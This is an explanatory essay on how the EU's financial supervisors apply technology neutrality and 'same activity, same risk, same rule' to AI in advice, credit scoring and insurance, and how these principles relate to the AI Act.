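# Technology neutrality and "same activity, same risk, same rule" in the European Supervisory Authorities' approach to AI

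## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

Technology neutrality is the principle that a rule should apply whichever technology a firm uses, without favouring or penalising any of them. In European financial regulation it usually appears beside the slogan "same activity, same risk, same rule", which means that firms doing the same thing with the same risk should meet the same requirements. Both ideas affect how the European Union's financial supervisors treat artificial intelligence. Banks use AI to help decide who gets a loan, insurers use it to set premiums, and investment firms use it to recommend products. The supervisors have started from the position that the law on lending, insurance and advice already covers these uses, because it applies to those activities however firms carry them out. The EU's AI Act has a different starting point because it regulates the technology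 itself.

### The three authorities and their powers

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the European Banking Authority (EBA), which covers banking; the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which covers insurance and workplace pensions; and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which covers securities markets. Most firms seldom deal with them directly. National authorities license and inspect firms, joined by the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks, and the ESAs work above them at EU level. The ESAs' *Joint Committee Final Report on Big Data* (2018) describes their task as watching for new risks and, where needed, taking measures to protect consumers, keep firms and markets sound, and bring supervisory practice closer together across countries. They coordinate in the Joint Committee, a forum for keeping their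 practices consistent, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish Joint Annual Report for 2024*.

None of the three ESAs can pass a law. The European Commission proposes EU legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) adopt it. The ESAs may give these institutions opinions, on request or unprompted, and they reach joint positions by consensus, as they explained in their 2022 advice to the Commission on digital finance, the *Joint European Supervisory Authority response*. They also draft technical standards, which bind firms only once the Commission adopts them, and issue guidelines, which national authorities must either follow or give reasons for not following. Their remit covers only finance. In the big data report they declined to interpret the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, although much of the report concerned personal data. So when the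 ESAs call existing law sufficient for some new tool, they are telling supervisors how to apply that law and telling lawmakers, who are free to disagree, that they need not act yet.

### Neutral rules and equal treatment

Technology neutrality concerns how lawmakers write a rule and how supervisors apply it, while "same activity, same risk, same rule" concerns how firms fare relative to one another. A rule can satisfy one principle and fail the other, though people often confuse the two.

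A rule can be technology-neutral and still treat firms that carry out the same activity differently. If a lending rule does not mention technology but binds only banks, a bank must follow it whether a clerk or a neural network scores the applicants, but an online platform that makes the same loans does not have to. A rule can also treat firms equally while singling out a technology. EU financial law has never been entirely technology-neutral. For example, MiFID II, the EU law on investment services, contains special controls on algorithmic trading, meant to stop automated orders from disrupting markets. These controls bind every investment firm that trades by algorithm, whatever its size or age.

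"Same activity, same risk, same rule" means that if two firms carry on the same activity with the same risk, the same rule should apply to both. Lawmakers can treat two firms that do the same thing differently without breaching the principle if their risks differ. Without "same risk", the principle would be much stronger, because the same rule should then apply to every firm carrying on the activity, whatever its risk.

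Risk can differ for at least two reasons: the firms differ, as when one holds the public's deposits and the other doesn't, or their tools differ. Most of the debate about fintech (technology-enabled finance) has been about differences between firms. With AI, the question is whether the tool changes the risk, and here the two principles can conflict. If a model trained on data exposes loan applicants to a danger that a traditional scorecard does not, a special rule for such models would be consistent with "same activity, same risk, same rule" but would not be technology-neutral.

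### One recommendation, three advisers

The rules on investment advice show what neutrality requires in practice. Under MiFID II, a firm that gives personal advice must find out what the client knows about investing, what she owns and could afford to lose, what her goals are, and how much risk she will tolerate. It may recommend only products that suit her in all these respects. It must also give retail clients a statement of how the advice fits their circumstances.

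For example, a 63-year-old client with €50,000 in savings might plan to retire in two years and say that losing more than a tenth of the money would hurt her badly. A firm's recommendation to put all her savings into a share fund that fell by a third in its worst year would be unsuitable, whether it came from a human adviser or an AI system.

A human adviser interviews her. He has to ask the right questions and match the product to her answers. The firm has to train him, make sure that commission does not influence his advice, and keep records. If a supervisor queries the advice a year later, he can give his reasons, though he may have thought of them afterwards.

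With a fixed decision tree, she answers the same questions in an online form. Because she will retire within three years and has a low tolerance for loss, the tree recommends short-dated bonds. Nobody assesses her case individually, so the firm has to do its suitability work earlier, when it writes the questions and sets the thresholds. Entry errors matter more than they do in a meeting with an adviser. A human adviser would probably notice if she gave 20 instead of 2 as the number of years until she retires, but the tree needs a programmed check to catch the mistake. A badly placed threshold will also misdirect every client who gives the same answers. However, anyone can read the branch and see why she got bonds.

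A model that learns from data takes her answers, perhaps adds her transaction history, and produces a recommendation from patterns in the records of earlier clients. The firm must still know her circumstances, recommend only what suits her, and give her the explanation. But nobody programmed specific instructions for a client like her. If the records come from advisers who pushed the share fund on people near retirement, the model may have learned to do the same. So the firm has to examine the data the model learned from, test its recommendations on many kinds of client (including kinds that are rare in the data), and keep enough records to reconstruct what happened. The ESAs said in 2018 that record-keeping duties still apply when big data tools make all or part of a decision. They also said that the conflicts of interest a firm must prevent or manage include biases that favour the firm's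 own interests.

Under the rules that implement MiFID II, a firm that advises through an automated system keeps full responsibility for assessing suitability. The duty is therefore the same in all three cases, but the work of meeting it and proving that the firm has met it differs a good deal. If a firm cannot show that its learned model gives suitable advice, either the firm breaches an existing duty by using the model, or its supervisor accepts weaker proof than a decision tree would have provided. The supervisor cannot choose between these outcomes on the basis of a neutral rule alone.

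### Who used which words

When the ESAs stated the idea in 2018, they cited the European Commission's *FinTech* (2017), a consultation document published in March 2017. In it, Commission staff named three core principles for technology in finance: technological neutrality, proportionality and market integrity. They defined a neutral policy as one that ensures "the same activity is subject to the same regulation", however the firm delivers the service. This definition makes equal treatment part of neutrality but does not mention risk. Risk matters only under proportionality, the principle that rules should reflect factors such as a firm's size, complexity and systemic significance.

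The document was a staff working paper, not settled policy. In it, staff also asked whether the use of AI needed enhanced oversight, for instance an initial and continuing review of the algorithms for transparency and reliability. This question is in some tension with the paper's first principle. It shows that the text the ESAs cite for neutrality already contained doubt about whether neutral rules would be enough for AI.

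Two months later, the European Parliament's *FinTech* (2017), a non-binding resolution passed by 544 votes to 107, called for laws and supervision based on a short list of principles that kept the two ideas separate. One item was "Same services and same risks: the same rules should apply", regardless of a firm's legal form or its location in the Union, and another was technology neutrality. Members also complained that companies could face different regulation for substantially identical activities, and they wanted a better balance between "regulating the institution" and "regulating the activity".

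Firms were probably using a shorter version of the principle before Commission staff published theirs. The ESAs' consultation on big data drew 68 responses, and some respondents, particularly banks, objected that fintech start-ups and large technology companies escaped restrictions on cloud computing, prudential requirements (rules on capital and financial soundness) and rules on pay. A number of respondents asked for "same business, same rules", with no mention of risk. Responses were due by 17 March 2017, six days before the date that the ESAs give for the Commission's document. Fernando Restoy, chairman of the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements, also said that the industry had been first to propose "same activity, same regulation", in *Regulating fintech*, a speech to members of the European Parliament (Restoy, 2021).

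The fullest defence of the idea came in December 2019 from the Expert Group on Regulatory Obstacles to Financial Innovation. The Commission had asked these outside experts to review whether EU financial law suited innovative technologies, according to the group's *Q & A on the Report* (2019). The 14 members included representatives of the large incumbents BBVA, Axa, Barclays and ING, as Finextra's *EC expert group issues call to action on fintech regulation* reported. In passages that Linklaters' *How level should the regulatory playing field be?* reproduces, the group recommended a framework in which "activities that create the same risks should be governed by the same rules". The experts wanted regulators to judge whether two activities are alike by their effects, such as the risk to consumers, and they accepted that the same activity could attract different rules where the risks differed.

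The European Commission adopted the three-part slogan in its *Digital Finance Strategy for the EU* (2020), which promised particular attention to "same activity, same risk, same rules" so that existing institutions and newcomers would compete on equal terms. The wording still varied, and that same month Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, in remarks carried by Mondo Visione, used "same risk, same rules, same regulation", which leaves out the activity. In February 2021 the Commission asked the ESAs for advice on "same activity, same risk, same rules" issues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission asks ESAs for technical advice on digital finance* (2021).

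Stakeholders adopted similar wording. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises the authority but does not speak for it, endorsed "same activity, same risk, same regulation" in July 2021. It also interpreted technology neutrality to mean that newcomers should not be disadvantaged against incumbents, and that newcomers providing regulated services should follow the same framework as incumbents. The group cited the EU Court of Justice's decision on Uber in Spain, which classified the business as a transport service even though it operated through an app. FESE (2021), the federation of European stock exchanges, preferred "same business, same risk, same rules". BBVA Research's *Implementing the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation"* (2021), published in October, focused on the "same risk" element.

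In the 2018 big data report and the 2022 advice, the ESAs jointly state the principle that the same or similar activities should meet the same or very similar requirements whatever the technology. Neither passage uses the slogan "same activity, same risk, same rule" or makes equal risk a condition. The slogan may well appear in another of the ESAs' many joint texts. Still, the Commission used it in its request for advice and stakeholders used it in their replies, while the ESAs' own wording was closer to the Commission's from 2017.

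### Rules for activities and rules for entities

The slogan reflects an older choice between activity-based and entity-based rules. An activity-based rule, such as the duty to give suitable advice, binds anyone who carries out a certain activity. An entity-based rule binds a type of firm, usually through its licence, and covers everything the firm does. Bank capital requirements are entity-based because they depend on the bank's whole balance sheet. Those who want equal rules for equal activities tend to want more activity-based regulation.

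Restoy argued for the opposite in *Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, and again in his speech. His best example compares a company that lends its shareholders' money with a bank that lends money from depositors, who can demand it back at any time. The two may make identical loans, but if enough of them fail, the company's owners take the loss, whereas the bank's depositors may run and the trouble may spread. Banks therefore need capital and liquidity rules, and lenders that take no deposits do not need the same ones. Restoy thinks level competition matters, but he puts financial stability first.

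Some risks also arise from the combination of a group's activities rather than from any single one. A large technology company can use data from its other services to grow quickly in payments or credit, and if it also sells cloud computing to banks, its failure could stop many banks at once. Restoy therefore wanted more entity-based rules on competition and operational resilience for such companies.

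However, he saw no reason to treat providers of the same service differently under rules on consumer protection and money laundering. He said EU law in these areas was already mostly activity-based, citing MiFID's conduct rules as an example. But he conceded that supervisors may enforce such rules more strictly against banks, partly because banks are bigger and partly because different authorities oversee different kinds of firm.

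Omar Salem, a lawyer at Linklaters, wondered whether Restoy and the expert group were talking at cross purposes, and to a considerable extent they were. Applied to the lending example, the three-part slogan leads to Restoy's own conclusion that the rules may differ because the risks differ. His argument refutes the two-part version that bank respondents had asked for. The two sides still disagreed about direction, since the experts wanted to move away from regulation by type of institution and to apply their principle even to prudential rules, whereas Restoy thought that this could endanger financial stability.

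Under Restoy's distinction, investment advice is a matter for activity-based rules, so his argument does not weaken the case for the suitability duty. It does, however, reveal a risk that the duty cannot address. Commission staff warned in 2017 that if automated advisers all profile their clients in the same standard way, those clients may buy and sell at the same time. The market could then become less stable even if every firm complied and every recommendation suited the client who received it.

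## How did the ESAs apply it to robo-advice, big data and digital finance?

Between 2015 and 2022 the ESAs jointly examined robo-advice, big data and digital finance, and each time considered whether existing law was enough. For robo-advice and big data they concluded that it was, for the time being. For digital finance they recommended changes in areas from consumer protection to the supervision of corporate groups.

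### Robo-advice

In the *Joint Committee Discussion Paper on automation in financial advice* (December 2015), the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) asked what action, if any, supervisors should take on automated financial advice. The market was small. The ESAs cited a research firm's estimate that automated services would manage $20 billion worldwide by the end of 2015 and $450 billion by 2020. Most of the tools were simple, and many were decision trees, such as an online questionnaire that recommends against a loan if the customer answers yes to three particular questions.

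At this stage the ESAs chose to describe robo-advice on a "blank sheet of paper", without checking each risk against the legislation, though they acknowledged that existing rules might reduce some of the risks. Because EU law had no common definition of advice, they also counted as advice anything that a consumer could reasonably take for it. MiFID defined investment advice, and the coming law on insurance distribution would follow that definition closely, but in banking the definition of advisory services covered only mortgage credit.

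All financial advice carries risks, so the ESAs concentrated on those that came from automation. They included a risk that human advisers also pose only if a tool could make it more likely or more harmful. This is the comparison that the words "same risk" call for. By 2018 they were sorting the results into four groups:

- Consumers may have too little information or be unable to process it. A client may enter her gross income where the tool needs her net income, with no adviser there to notice.
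- The tool may go wrong through programming errors, hacking or manipulation. One error can affect many clients at once, and a firm's compliance staff may have little practice in questioning an algorithm.
- Liability may be unclear. If one company's tool collects the answers and another's makes the recommendation, the client may not know where to complain.
- Many people may use similar tools and so take the same action at the same time, the danger that Commission staff also raised in 2017.

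So the ESAs had found that automation could change the risk. They thought it could also lower some risks, because a good algorithm treats similar clients alike. They also expected automated advice to be easier to audit, since a firm can document a decision tree's logic in advance and check it afterwards, but that reasoning applies poorly to models that learn from data.

The paper drew 68 responses, and the ESAs published their conclusions on 16 December 2016. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint Committee of ESAs report on automation in financial advice* (2016), they found that several directives, including MiFID II and the Mortgage Credit Directive, already applied to automated advice without mentioning it and might mitigate some of the risks to an extent. They also thought widespread harm was unlikely while robo-advice was still at an early stage. For both reasons, they decided not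 to develop new joint requirements across the three sectors for the time being.

Neutrality supports only part of this reasoning, because it explains why an existing duty applies to a robo-adviser but doesn't create one. In 2015 the ESAs had noted that MiFID obliges investment firms to assess a client's knowledge and experience whether a person or a tool gives the advice. They had also warned that where no law for the sector imposed such an obligation, consumers were more likely to mistake a tool's output for personal advice and act on it. A client who asked a tool about investment funds could therefore have more protection than one who asked a similar tool about a personal loan. Treating people and machines alike within each sector doesn't remove that difference. The ESAs did recognise the inconsistent definitions of advice as a problem, but mainly as a barrier to the growth of automated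 advice.

The ESAs returned to automated advice in their *Joint Committee Report on the results of the monitoring exercise* (September 2018), which was based on a survey of national authorities that March. The market was growing slowly. Established firms, often in partnership with fintech companies, offered most of the services, and some firms were developing self-learning advice tools. No national authority reported new domestic legislation on automated advice. Authorities stressed that, under the "technology neutrality principle", people who use these tools should be as well informed and protected as people with a human adviser. The ESAs decided that no immediate action was necessary because growth was limited and the risks had not materialised.

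Several national authorities had examined robo-advisers specifically, through questionnaires, inspections or thematic reviews, and Luxembourg's was preparing a dedicated set of suitability checks. Others reported no specific activity. They said they supervised robo-advisers under the principle of "technological neutrality and proportionality", within the same framework as other firms, and discussed automated models during ordinary inspections. Applying neutrality to supervision in this way goes further than requiring equal protection for clients. If automation makes certain failures more likely, a supervisor may have to examine different things to protect clients of robo-advisers and human advisers equally.

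It also weakens the evidence that the risks had not materialised. Very few authorities could say how many clients used automated advice, so we cannot calculate a complaint rate from the low number of complaints. An authority that never examines robo-advisers as a group is also less likely to notice a problem specific to them, and clients with unsuitable investments may not complain until markets fall. The French authorities had examined robo-advisers and found that fully automated advice was still very scarce and that most mis-selling occurred where firms used both the internet and the telephone. These findings give some support to the ESAs' decision to wait and see, but they provide little evidence of how fully automated tools would perform with many clients.

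The ESAs strengthened their 2016 conclusion when they summarised it in the follow-up. In 2016 they wrote that the law "might, to an extent, mitigate some of the risks", but in the follow-up they wrote that it "can address the risks identified". The survey gave them little reason for the change. National authorities largely confirmed that the risks were still valid, and the shortage of complaints could be due to good law or to a small market.

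### ESMA's expectations for automated tools

By then ESMA, acting alone, had given investment firms more specific instructions. Its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, published in May 2018, cover every firm that gives investment advice or manages clients' portfolios, regardless of how it deals with those clients, but some passages are about automated tools.

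A firm that provides robo-advice should tell clients how far humans are involved and whether they can ask to speak to one. It should explain that clients' answers directly affect the recommendation, what other information the system uses, and how and when the firm will update their information. The firm should also document the purpose and design of its algorithms, keep a written test strategy with test cases and results, control and record changes, and have enough skilled staff to review the advice. It should be able to detect errors and, where necessary, suspend the service. ESMA applied the testing expectations to any algorithm that underpins a suitability assessment, including software that a human adviser consults.

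Providers of automated advice objected during the consultation. They wanted the same framework as traditional advisers and feared extra burdens that would not better protect investors. ESMA replied that it did not intend to add requirements for robo-advisers, only to highlight points that matter more when clients have little or no contact with staff. It made one concession, confirming that firms need not disclose their algorithms to clients in detail, after several respondents argued that the average retail investor could not evaluate them.

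Strictly speaking, these expectations are not technology-neutral, since firms do not keep change logs for human advisers. ESMA's defence is that the duty stays the same and the guidelines only set out what it takes to meet that duty with an algorithm. This seems right, though incomplete. In the earlier example of the 63-year-old saver, a firm that had tested its learned model on clients close to retirement would have had a fair chance of catching its bias towards the share fund. But ESMA did not define how much a firm must be able to explain about a model's reasoning. It asked firms to include decision trees or decision rules in their documentation "where relevant", which suits the older tools best. The guidelines also do not express absolute obligations, so ESMA uses "should" in them and reserves "must" and "shall" for what MiFID II itself requires.

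ESMA kept the special treatment of robo-advice when it revised its suitability guidelines. The *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) contain the same definition of robo-advice and the same four disclosures to clients. They add that robo-advisers need arrangements for handling, with little human contact, clients who say they want sustainable investments but do not specify what kind. The revised version came into force on 3 October 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023).

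### Big data

On 19 December 2016, three days after publishing their robo-advice conclusions, the ESAs opened a consultation on big data. They asked what opportunities and problems arise when financial firms analyse very large, varied and fast-moving collections of data. The consultation drew 68 responses, which were the main evidence for the final report of March 2018.

Most respondents thought the existing framework was sufficient and saw too little evidence of harm to justify more regulation. Others expected some customers to lose out. For example, people in flood-prone areas may struggle to insure their homes if insurers assess risk more finely. Some were also concerned about firms charging different prices for the same service depending on how customers behave. Respondents from the consumer side, and some from universities and industry, wanted supervisors to be able to investigate whether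 firms were using certain kinds of data against customers' interests.

The ESAs decided against proposing legislation. They noted that financial legislation aims to be technology-neutral, so that firms compete on equal terms and remain free to innovate. They wrote that it therefore applies to big data tools even where it does not mention them. The ESAs admitted that lawmakers had not designed many of the existing duties with the risks of big data in mind, but said these duties were "applicable irrespective of the technological context" and could deal with "a number of risks". They considered new legislation "premature" because the GDPR and the new laws on payments, investment services and insurance distribution had only just taken effect or had yet to do so.

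The ESAs claimed that the law applied, that it could deal with a number of the risks, and that it was too soon to change it. Technology neutrality establishes only the first claim. Whether the duties are adequate depends on what happens when firms and supervisors apply them, which the ESAs promised to monitor. Calling change "premature" was reasonable, given that the GDPR would not apply until May 2018. But the evidence was thin at that point. EIOPA was planning a review for later that year to collect empirical evidence on how insurers used big data in pricing, underwriting and claims.

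The ESAs matched requirements in existing sectoral legislation to uses of big data to show how those requirements could cover new risks.

The outsourcing rules are the easiest to apply. Firms that use big data are especially likely to buy data or computing power from outside suppliers. A firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for it, however many suppliers are involved, and must not let the arrangement prevent supervisors from checking its compliance. These duties apply whether the supplier keeps paper files or runs a machine-learning system.

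The duty to handle complaints fairly covers big data tools that predict which customers will complain, though its drafters are unlikely to have imagined them. An insurer might use such a tool to make lower offers to claimants who seem unlikely to protest. The ESAs wrote that firms' analytics must not harm consumers in this way. A supervisor could act on that, but would first have to find out what the tool was predicting and how the insurer was using the result.

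The duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally is the broadest of the three. The ESAs considered it particularly important where firms use big data to profile consumers, and they told firms to adopt procedures that promote fair and non-discriminatory practices. They did not explain when profiling becomes unfair. The duty applies when a firm charges more in a flood zone because the risk is higher, or charges a loyal customer more because she rarely compares prices, but it does not establish whether either practice is unfair.

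The ESAs also thought that data protection, cybersecurity and consumer law were better suited than financial law to address some of the risks. They listed the rights that the GDPR gives people when firms profile them or automate decisions about them. Consumers can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights depend on how the firm makes the decision, so a loan applicant whom a bank employee rejects without using a computer cannot rely on them. The ESAs therefore defended neutral financial law partly by pointing to a law that has special rules for automated decisions.

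They also suggested voluntary good practices. Firms could monitor their big data tools periodically, balance automated decisions with human intervention, take special care with data from social media, and be open with customers about what they do. Like ESMA's guidelines, these suggestions are specific to the technology, but they carry even less legal weight.

### Digital finance

The Commission's 2021 request for advice was mainly about how firms organise themselves. It covered value chains in which several companies each supply part of a service, platforms that bundle financial products, and groups that combine finance with other business. The ESAs replied on 31 January 2022 with ten recommendations for all three sectors and two for insurance alone.

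The ESAs kept to the principle that similar activities should meet the same or very similar requirements, so they wanted the Commission to assess, as a priority, whether to bring all crowdfunding platforms under EU rules against money laundering. The same outlook could also lead them not to propose new rules. EIOPA saw no pressing need for special rules on peer-to-peer insurance because relatively few people used it and existing regulation seemed to cover most of the business models. The ESAs had given much the same reasons for not proposing new rules on robo-advice in 2016.

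Recommendation 1 deals with a weakness of activity-based rules. A bank might make a loan after a platform has found the customer, a software company has scored her creditworthiness, and a cloud provider has run the software. The bank remains responsible for the loan, but its supervisor may be unable to examine the other companies or exercise powers over them. If many banks use the same supplier, its failure could also threaten financial stability. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), then still a proposal, would address the information technology risks in such chains, but the ESAs pointed out that it was not intended to cover other risks of relying on outside companies. They asked the Commission to take a "holistic approach" to the chain and to check regularly whether financial firms depended on providers that DORA might miss.

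In Recommendation 7 the ESAs dealt with entities rather than activities. They worried that new links between financial and non-financial business could bring systemic risk into finance. They suggested updating, and possibly expanding, the rules on consolidation, under which supervisors assess a group's finances as if it were a single firm. They also wanted the Commission to consider new structures for supervising mixed groups, inspired by the Financial Conglomerates Directive, which adds a layer of supervision for groups that span banking, insurance and investment services. Supervisors of a technology company that owns a lender and a payments firm might then look at the whole group as well as each licensed business.

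Under such a system, two lenders could make identical loans but face different supervision because one belonged to a technology group. As with Restoy's two lenders, "same activity, same risk, same rule" allows this only if the risks differ. The proposal is still technology-neutral because supervision depends on the combination of businesses a group owns, so a group with the same businesses but no AI would face the same supervision.

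The ESAs singled out AI in Recommendation 3, on preventing financial exclusion and improving people's digital and financial literacy. They said that this work "could include" further analysis of the data that AI and machine-learning models use, and of potential bias that leads to discrimination and exclusion. In 2018 they had treated bias as covered by existing duties on fairness and conflicts of interest. They now thought it might need separate study, although they proposed no rule and did not firmly recommend the study. It is also odd to pair bias with literacy, because even a loan applicant who understands digital finance perfectly cannot tell that a model turned her down because of bias in its data.

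Supervisors are responsible for finding such bias under existing law, but in Recommendation 5 the ESAs warned that national authorities might lack the expertise and resources to monitor digital markets effectively. This is a problem for the earlier decisions on robo-advice and big data, which relied on supervisors to apply old duties to new tools. The ESAs advised the Commission to consider how to strengthen authorities' skills and resources, and welcomed its plans for an academy to train supervisors in digital finance.

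## How does the principle fit with the AI Act, a law about a technology?

Suppose two banks receive identical applications for a €15,000 consumer loan. At the first, an employee calculates a score by adding up points for income, employment and past arrears from a printed table. At the second, an AI system trained on the bank's old loans calculates the score. The same banking law governs both decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is not technology-neutral, because it will also require the second bank, but not the first, to meet duties on matters such as human oversight and accuracy.

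Apart from some outright bans, the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only when a firm uses AI for a purpose on a list of high-risk uses. A firm therefore has to determine whether its tool is an AI system and whether the tool's purpose is on the list. Only the first test conflicts with technology neutrality, because the second depends on the activity.

The European Commission defends this arrangement in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). It called the existing financial rules "technology neutral" and said they continue to apply in full, but argued that financial law aims at financial stability, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This overstates the difference, since the Commission itself counts consumer protection among the sector's rules. Still, it explains how the Commission can consider neutral financial law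 robust and also want a law about AI.

The ESAs do not appear to have taken a joint position on the Act. On AI, they suggested only more study of data and bias in their 2022 advice on digital finance. EIOPA and the EBA addressed the Act separately.

### The two financial uses on the list

Both financial uses are in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

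The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, set out which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a system that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk, even if it also calculates how much capital the bank needs against its mortgages. A system that only calculates capital is not. Holiday loans fall outside the high-risk category because the Commission does not regard them as an essential service. Buying shares also falls outside, as do motor and home insurance, but private long-term care insurance and personal pensions are included.

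The Commission also lists assessing a product's suitability as an example of a use outside point 5(b), so long as the assessment plays no part in judging creditworthiness. On that reading, the learned model that advised the 63-year-old saver would not be high-risk, and her protection would still depend mainly on MiFID II.

The Commission's draft guidelines classify an AI system by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. A bank's credit-scoring system therefore remains high-risk even if an employee approves each score. A filter exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never applies to systems that profile people, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains.

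According to the Commission's draft, a high-risk system already in service when the new duties start to apply need not meet them unless its design later changes significantly. Two banks could therefore use the same AI system for the same purpose but have different duties because one installed it earlier. This departs from "same activity, same risk, same rule".

### EIOPA asks for an exception

In July 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, EIOPA asked them to leave insurance off the high-risk list for the time being. Its chair, Petra Hielkema (2022), supported the law's aims in *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, but wanted the Act only to recognise that AI mattered in finance and to leave the details to sectoral legislation. She suggested that lawmakers could reconsider after a full impact assessment.

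She gave several reasons. Insurers had used data and mathematical models for decades, and any risk from AI would affect either an insurer's soundness or its treatment of customers, both of which insurance supervisors already oversee. Insurance also has features that a general law might handle badly. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, check some pricing systems in a way that has no equivalent in other sectors, and insurers are allowed to set prices using data, such as age or disability, that some other businesses are not. Some duties would also overlap. For example, the Act would require a quality management system, although Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' finances and governance, already requires effective risk management.

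Even if these arguments justify letting insurance supervisors handle AI, insurance law may still need additions. Hielkema conceded that AI systems "were not widely used" when lawmakers adopted Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how insurance is sold, and that those laws therefore took no account of AI's specific features. She wrote that AI raised new risks, and proposed that EIOPA fill the gap with guidelines containing detailed requirements similar to the Act's. EIOPA later issued supervisory guidance in a 2025 Opinion on AI governance. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who should write the special expectations for insurers' use of AI and how binding they should be, rather than whether they were needed.

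In the letter, Hielkema also used a version of the slogan, "same risk, same rules", but to compare firms, not to compare AI with older models. She argued that small insurers and start-ups should get the same treatment as small firms in other sectors, including banking.

Lawmakers rejected her main request and put life and health insurance on the list, but other parts of the outcome are closer to what she wanted. She had argued that only the types of insurance that matter for fundamental rights should face specific requirements, and the list leaves out motor and home cover. She had also asked for a narrower approach to claims management, which the Commission now places outside point 5(c). Financial supervisors keep a central role, because the Act provides for them to oversee high-risk AI in financial services.

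### The EBA compares the Act with banking law

The EBA approached the Act differently. By November 2025 it was law, and the EBA set out to find how far its high-risk duties overlapped with the rules that banks already follow. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) describes the result as a mapping exercise. For credit scoring, the EBA set each duty under the Act beside related provisions of banking and payments law and sorted the duties into three groups, according to what the Act itself provides for banks:

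- **Derogation.** A bank that complies with the sector's rules on internal governance automatically meets most of the Act's duty to have a quality management system.
- **Integration.** The duty remains, but the bank can meet it through procedures it already has. It can make the risk management that the Act requires for an AI system part of its existing risk management.
- **No synergy foreseen.** The Act offers banks no shortcut. Human oversight of the AI system is an example.

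The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking rules, and described the governance rules for banks as "technology-neutral". This is useful for compliance departments, since a bank can obey both and reuse some of its existing work. But a bank that complies with one may still be breaking the other. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* similarly points out that the absence of contradictions does not mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly.

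The table gives some idea of how far apart they are. By Vixio's count, only one pairing was "fully aligned", the right to an explanation, and about a third of the Act's requirements had no comparable provision. The aligned pairing may rest on the EU's revised consumer credit law, adopted in 2023, which entitles borrowers to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. If so, the closest fit with the AI Act comes from a financial rule that is not technology-neutral, which is awkward for the idea that neutral rules are enough.

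A related provision may also have a different purpose from the Act's. The Act requires some deployers, including banks that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer and what the firm will do if the harm occurs. The EBA matched this duty to a single article that prohibits discrimination. A bank can comply with that article without examining its system in advance. The prohibition may help a rejected applicant who discovers that the system discriminated, while the assessment is meant to make the bank look for discrimination before anyone applies. The assessment also covers other rights, such as privacy.

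None of this proves that borrowers would be worse off under banking law alone. Where a requirement in the Act has no counterpart in banking law, it may add something valuable or only paperwork, and data protection law may cover part of the gap. The EBA compared legal texts, but answering this question would require comparing what banks do under each set of rules.

On 25 November 2025, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in finance by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions, according to the official summary of the European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*. The economic affairs committee's draft, the European Parliament's *Report on the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), described sectoral legislation as "mainly sufficient" for AI in its current form and called for a technology-neutral framework.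 Committee members worried that overlaps with the AI Act, and a lack of guidance on them, were discouraging firms from using AI. They also wanted continuous monitoring for gaps, and noted that supervisors lacked AI expertise and adequate tools for assessing advanced models.

The committee credited sectoral law alone, but the Commission's reply summarised the adopted resolution as saying that sectoral law "complemented by the AI Act" was largely sufficient. The committee's version is close to the ESAs' 2018 position, while the Commission's allows that financial law might not be enough without the Act.

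### One premium, two models

EIOPA returned to the Act in April 2026, when lawmakers were negotiating amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its letter to the EU institutions made two proposals, which the law-firm memo *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia, Simionato and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. One would let the three ESAs contribute to guidelines on how the Act applies to financial firms. The other would exempt from the high-risk list those life and health insurance systems "relying solely on" generalised linear or generalised additive models "under human supervision".

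A generalised linear model (GLM) adds up weighted factors, so anyone with the weights can see what each factor contributes. A generalised additive model (GAM) also adds up separate effects, but an effect can follow a curve. For example, risk might rise slowly with age until 60 and then steeply.

Take a 45-year-old woman who wants €200,000 of life cover for one year. She smokes and has high blood pressure. In an invented but typical GLM, the starting risk of death for someone her age is 0.001, or one in a thousand. The model adds its weights on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to multiplying the risk by a number for each factor, here 2 for smoking and 1.5 for high blood pressure:

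0.001 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.003

The insurer's expected cost is 0.003 × €200,000, or €600. With a fifth added for expenses and profit, her premium is €720. If she asks what smoking costs her, the insurer can remove the factor of 2 for smoking and answer that she would otherwise pay €360. A supervisor can ask why the factor is 2 and check it against the claims records.

Now suppose the insurer uses a model made of several hundred decision trees, which also produces €720. The insurer can change "smoker" to "non-smoker", run the model again and see the premium fall. But the effect of smoking now depends on her other answers, so the result may not hold for the next applicant, and there is no single number for smoking that a supervisor can question. The activity, the customer and the price are the same, and existing insurance law applies to both models, but mistakes are harder to find in this one.

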